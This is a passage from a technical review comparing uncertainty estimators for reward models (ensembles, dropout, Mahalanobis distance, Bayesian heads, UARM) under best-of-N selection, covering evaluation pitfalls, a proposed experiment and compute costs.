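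AUROC expresses the same relationship as the probability that a randomly chosen error has a larger u than a randomly chosen correct case. For a model that ranks 87 per cent of pairs correctly, as Xu's did on RewardBench, a rank correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 68 per cent.

For best-of-N, the AUROC should measure how well a method flags single responses that the proxy overrates. If answers are checked as right or wrong, a wrong answer near the top of the proxy ranking counts as overrated. If gold scores are graded, a tester can fit a line for each prompt that predicts the gold score g from the proxy score r across the candidates, and count the responses furthest below the line as overrated.

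The most direct test tracks the gold score of the selected response as N grows. This measures what a developer wants, but a higher gold score doesn't prove that u detects errors. Part of the gain from an ensemble comes from averaging, and part of the gain from penalizing uncertainty may come from choosing typical answers in the right format.

### Errors across prompts and within one prompt

Uncertainty shared by all the candidate answers to a prompt can't change which one is chosen, but it can still produce a good AUROC over a mixed set of prompts. In the invented example below, a reward model whose training data included few tax comparisons scores four answers to a chat question and four to a tax question.

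| Answer | r | g | u | Overrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Chat 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Chat 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Chat 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Tax 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tax 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tax 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tax 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | No |

Pairing each overrated answer with each accurate one gives 16 pairs. The overrated answer has the larger u in nine, the two tie in six, and the accurate answer has the larger u in one. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is 75 per cent. But best-of-4 returns Chat 1 and Tax 1 for every λ. Both are overrated, and a better answer was available each time.

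The AUROC can be high even when the penalty does harm. Suppose each prompt has ten answers, with one overrated answer to the chat prompt and nine to the tax prompt, and suppose that within each prompt the overrated answers have slightly *smaller* values of u than the accurate ones. The AUROC over all 20 answers is still 81 per cent, although every comparison between an overrated and an accurate answer to the same prompt is wrong.

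The problem is easy to fix by computing the AUROC separately among the candidates for each prompt, then averaging over prompts. None of the comparisons below does this.

### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, the most systematic comparison on reward models, tests four methods: 20 small heads on a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, MCD-DPO with 20 dropout masks, and a Bayesian linear head. It tunes each method on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 preference comparisons) and tests it on RewardBench. It also repeats the training on two other datasets, with 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

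The reward models started from either Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models built on Qwen 3. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit compute, the researchers ran the LoRA ensemble and MCD-DPO only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

Each method gives a response an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant that the researchers set for each method. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and wrongly, and let CT and CF be the numbers of confident predictions among them. The researchers then calculate

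ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 50 of them confidently, and 20 wrongly, 5 of them confidently. Its score is 50/(80 + 0.2 × 20) − 5/(20 + 0.2 × 80) = 50/84 − 5/36, or about 0.46. The constant 0.2 is a compromise between 0 and 1. If it were 0, the score would ignore accuracy and compare only the share of confident predictions among right and wrong ones. If it were 1, the score would be the share of all pairs that are confidently right minus the share that are confidently wrong.

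The compromise makes the score hard to interpret as a test of u. If u is zero for every response, no intervals overlap, so every prediction counts as confident. A reward model with 80 per cent accuracy then scores 0.40, and one with 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.62. An accurate reward model with no uncertainty estimate can therefore outrank a less accurate one whose estimate is informative.

Even a constant u can raise the ranking score. Suppose that half of the pairs have a gap of 0.5 between their rewards and half have a gap of 3, and that the model is right as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, which is 62 and 95 per cent of the time respectively. With u at zero, the ranking score is 0.37. If every response has the same u, just large enough that only the pairs with a gap of 3 count as confident, the score rises to 0.51. The increase comes entirely from the gap between the rewards,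 which best-of-N already uses.

The ranking score also depends on the scale of u. If u were ten times too large, nearly all the intervals would overlap and the score would fall close to zero, whereas in best-of-N a smaller λ would fully correct the error. Finally, the intervals treat the uncertainties of the two responses as separate. Uncertainty that both responses share, such as the Bayesian head's uncertainty about a subject, widens both intervals even though it cancels when the responses are compared.

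The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers show these scores only in charts and draw no firm recommendation from them. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads leave the language model frozen, and both did much better with Skywork than with Qwen 3. On Qwen 3 they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and MCD-DPO, which also adjust the weights inside the model. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

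These findings are useful to anyone building a reward model, but they are weaker evidence about uncertainty, because a better starting model raises accuracy, which in turn raises the ranking score. According to the paper's appendix, the Skywork models had both higher accuracy and a larger share of confident correct predictions.

The methods differed little in calibration, with an expected calibration error typically below 0.1 for all of them. The researchers also checked the bounds that the intervals imply for the probability of a preference, counting an error only when the actual share of labels fell outside the bounds. These errors were also mostly small, but they rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest Qwen model. Bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass this check, so it can detect intervals that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide to be useful.

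The dropout result is especially hard to interpret because MCD-DPO uses an implicit reward as well as a different uncertainty estimate. If it ranks below a LoRA ensemble, the reason could be dropout or the implicit reward. Separating the two would require testing dropout on the same scalar reward model that the other methods use.

The researchers did not test Mahalanobis distance, but their Bayesian head is even closer to it than the one described earlier, because they dropped the factor s(1 − s) from the formula for H to save computation. Every comparison therefore counts equally, however close it was. Their result is the nearest thing to a side-by-side test of Mahalanobis distance in the features of ordinary reward models, and it is fairly encouraging. It doesn't show that the distance would help selection, because the researchers ran no best-of-N test and left aside applications such as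 reinforcement learning to study the estimates in isolation.

### Error on the most certain half

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on a simpler measure. For each method, they sorted the test responses by its uncertainty estimate u and computed the prediction error on the half with the lowest values. Their reward models predict a rating for a single response instead of learning from pairs. The ratings measure helpfulness in the HelpSteer dataset, overall quality in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. Predicting ratings removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores and makes it possible to compute an error for each prediction.

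The table shows dropout, a deep ensemble (separately trained networks) and the paper's own method, UARM. The baseline has no uncertainty estimate, so the researchers chose half of its test cases at random. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Measure | Random half | Dropout | Deep ensemble | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | R² | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
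| HelpSteer | Squared error | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | R² | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
| UltraFeedback | Squared error | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | R² | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.985 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Squared error | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

The ensemble's R² is about 0.02 higher than dropout's on all three datasets, but dropout's squared error is a third lower on PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper also reports mean absolute error, which is much lower for dropout on PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower on HelpSteer (0.506 versus 0.509).

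The measures can disagree because each method selects a different half of the data. R² equals 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the ratings in that half, so the figures in the table give the variance. On PKU-SafeRLHF it is about 0.53 for the half with the lowest dropout uncertainty, 0.92 for the ensemble's half and 1.15 for a random half. Dropout gave its lowest uncertainty to responses with similar ratings, where even a crude prediction has a small error. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's half had the lower variance, 1.29 compared with 2.41 for dropout's, which accounts for most of the ensemble's large lead in squared error.

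Each method also makes its own predictions, and averaging improves the ensemble's predictions even if its u is uninformative. If the ensemble's R² on all UltraFeedback cases were already 0.63, its uncertainty estimate would have contributed nothing. Comparing each method's error on all cases with its error on the certain half would separate how accurate its predictions are from how well it flags unreliable ones, but the table of results covers only the certain half. Using one predictor throughout and changing only u would be better still.

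UARM has the best figures in every row. Its network predicts quantiles of the rating, which divide the possible ratings into slices of equal probability, for example 20 slices of 5 per cent each. For each response in a held-out calibration set, the method tries the narrowest single slice, then the narrowest run of two neighbouring slices, and so on until the run contains the actual rating. It then finds the number of slices that is enough for 90 per cent of the calibration responses. The interval for a new response is the narrowest run of that many slices, and its width is u. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to guarantee how often an interval contains the true value.

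The guarantee holds on average for new responses from the same source as the calibration set, but best-of-N doesn't return an average response. If 5 per cent of 512 candidates have ratings below their intervals, that is about 26 responses, and these are among the overrated ones that selection tends to favour. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee for each individual response, but it holds only as the calibration data grow without limit and the quantile predictions become exact.

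UARM may also lead because it measures something different. Its intervals are wide where people disagree, so u includes aleatoric uncertainty. The test ratings contain the same disagreement, which counts as prediction error, so an estimator of label noise has an advantage over ensembles and dropout, which are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. If the gold score is the average rating, a prediction can be exactly right even when individual ratings vary a lot, and penalising it would be a mistake.

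All these tests use held-out responses from the same datasets as the training data, and none were chosen for their high scores. Pan and colleagues designed UARM to reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but they describe their main experiments as offline and leave broader tests during training to future work.

### Different tests, different winners

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared many estimators on photographs of faces using several tests, and the results show how much the choice of test can matter. The estimators included a last-layer Laplace approximation, the Bayesian output layer described earlier. Higher is better in the first two rows of the table, and lower is better in the last two.

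| Test | Last-layer Laplace | Dropout (p = 0.1) | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unrelated images (AUROC) | 0.926 | 0.849 | 0.810 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Error among the more certain cases, log loss | 0.253 | 0.276 | 0.308 |
| Error among the more certain cases, share wrong | 0.633 | 0.854 | 0.616 |

The ensemble is the worst of the three at detecting unrelated images and the best at choosing which images to label. For detecting errors among the more certain cases, the ranking depends on how one counts an error. These rankings may not carry over to text, but there too, an estimator that detects unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily detect wrong predictions. Most of the evidence for Mahalanobis distance comes from tests like the one in the first row. Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the log-loss figure from 0.276 to 0.387.

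*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, an early comparison of ensembles and dropout in preference learning, also used them to choose what to label. Its agents trained on simulated control tasks, such as steering a ball through a maze. At each step, the method obtained a label for the pair of trajectories whose order the ensemble members, or the dropout passes, disagreed on most.

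Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement produced a better agent than choosing them by dropout disagreement on 13 of 16 tasks. Scores were scaled so that 0 is a random agent and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. But 11 of the tasks are poor tests, because the researchers found that an agent did nearly as well on them, or better, when a constant or zero replaced every reward. On the five tasks where the reward clearly mattered, the ensemble beat dropout every time. It averaged 97.5, against 71.9 for dropout and 87.1 for pairs chosen at random, so dropout did worse on average than using no uncertainty estimate. According to the paper's discussion, the ensemble also beat random choice on all five, but the paper's table shows random choice ahead on a traffic task, at 110.1 to 89.0. Each figure averages only three runs.

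This result favours ensembles, but the networks were small and the task was different. The task was to choose pairs whose labels would teach the reward model a lot, whereas uncertainty estimates in best-of-N have to identify responses whose scores are too high. Even for choosing pairs to label, ensemble disagreement did no better than chance with the language models that Gleave and Irving tested.

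### The missing experiment

Searches of arXiv found no study that compares ensembles, dropout and Mahalanobis distance on the same reward model under best-of-N, though one may exist elsewhere. Among the closest papers, *RewardUQ* and Pan and colleagues compare methods but don't test selection. Yu and colleagues test selection but none of these three estimators, and Miao and colleagues test Mahalanobis distance but not best-of-N.

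The experiment would not be very difficult. One language model would write 512 responses to each prompt, and researchers would test every estimator on the same stored pool, using random subsets of it for smaller N. For mathematics prompts, the gold scores would come from checking the answers. The checker should accept a correct answer in any format, so that an estimator gets no credit for spotting a missing final line. For open-ended prompts, a large reward model trained on separate data could score the whole pool, and people would judge only the responses that the methods select.

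Comparing these methods requires more prompts than usual. Suppose two methods select answers that differ in correctness on 10 per cent of prompts. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1.4 percentage points, so a test would often miss a true difference of 2 points. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.7 points, and a test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect a 2-point difference about 80 per cent of the time.

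Every method should use the same proxy score r, taken from one reward model, and differ only in its uncertainty estimate u. The researchers would train four more reward models on the same comparisons to form an ensemble of five, and centre each member's scores within each prompt. Monte Carlo dropout would use the first model, which should have been trained with dropout, and apply the same masks to all the candidates. Mahalanobis distance would use the same model's final features, with each prompt's average subtracted and a covariance fitted to the responses in the preference data. The researchers could add a Bayesian head and feature-prediction error with little extra work. A second round would replace r with the five models' mean score for every method, to test whether any u still helps when the scores are already averaged.

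Three controls would guard against crediting an estimator wrongly. The first shuffles the values of u among the candidates for each prompt, which keeps their size and spread but removes any information about individual responses. The second uses the response's length as u, and the third uses its negative log-probability under the language model. If an estimator does no better than length, there is little reason to use it. The researchers would choose λ separately for each estimator and each N, on prompts not used in the final test.

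Researchers could also test what each estimator reacts to by creating the three causes of wrong scores on purpose. They would train one set of reward models on the original comparisons and one set on each of three altered versions. The first version would have 25 per cent of its labels reversed, to add noise. The second would have the labels of close comparisons changed to favour the longer answer, to teach a bias. The third would leave out all comparisons that contain a certain kind of response, such as answers with tables, to make that kind unfamiliar. Removing a subject would be less useful, because it would make all the candidates for a prompt unfamiliar together. Training five models on each of the four versions would take 20 runs.

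The results should include the gold score at every N and the AUROC for detecting overrated responses within each prompt. The AUROC should cover only candidates that might win, say the 26 with the highest proxy scores out of 512. Both are worth reporting because they can disagree. If penalising Mahalanobis distance raised the gold score while its AUROC stayed at 50 per cent, the gain would have to come from something other than detecting overrated responses among these candidates. If the AUROC were high but the gold score didn't move, λ might be wrong, or the pool might contain no better response to switch to.

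### Costs

The usual argument against ensembles is that they take too much computation. Pan and colleagues call their overhead prohibitive for large language models in reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues chose their Gaussian-process layer partly because it needs only one pass for each pair. Best-of-N is less demanding, because it scores each response only once and doesn't have to keep up with a training run. Still, scoring 512 candidates takes 2,560 passes with five reward models, and 10,240 with 20 dropout masks through the whole network.

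A developer can often avoid most of these passes without changing the result. If u is never negative, a response's penalised score can't exceed its proxy score. The developer can therefore score all the candidates with a single reward model, then compute u for each in turn, starting with the highest score. The search can stop once the next proxy score is no higher than the best penalised score so far, because no remaining candidate can beat it. With the four candidates from the earlier example and λ = 1, C has a penalised score of 1.9 and D has 2.6. B's proxy score is 2.6, so the search can stop after two values of u. The shortcut doesn't work if r is the mean of the ensemble, since every member then has to score every response. If scores are centred, each member has to score at least a sample of the candidates to estimate its offset.

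The methods also require different kinds of access to the reward model. Someone who receives only its scores can't use dropout, Mahalanobis distance or a Bayesian head, but can form an ensemble from several such models.

The figures in the table are for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 16 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter, and a feature vector with 4,096 entries. The memory figures are approximate.

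| Method | Extra training | Passes per response | Extra memory | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full reward models | Four more training runs | 5 | 64 GB | Preference data, or scores from five existing models |
| Eight LoRA adapters | Eight runs that update few weights | 8 | About 1 GB | Model weights and preference data |
| Twenty small heads | Heads only | 1 | 0.02 GB | Features and preference data |
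| Dropout through the network, 20 masks | None, or one run with dropout on | 20, plus 1 for the ordinary score | Almost none | Model weights |
| Dropout before a linear output layer | None, or one run with dropout on | 1, using the variance formula | Almost none | Features and output weights |
| Mahalanobis distance | None, but one pass over the reference set | 1 | 0.07 GB | Features and unlabelled reference responses |
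| Bayesian linear head | None, but one pass over the comparisons | 1 | 0.07 GB | Features and preference data |
| Feature-prediction error | A ten-layer predictor, on up to 5,000 responses | 1, plus 1 through the predictor | Up to about 5 GB | A hidden layer, prompts and the language model |
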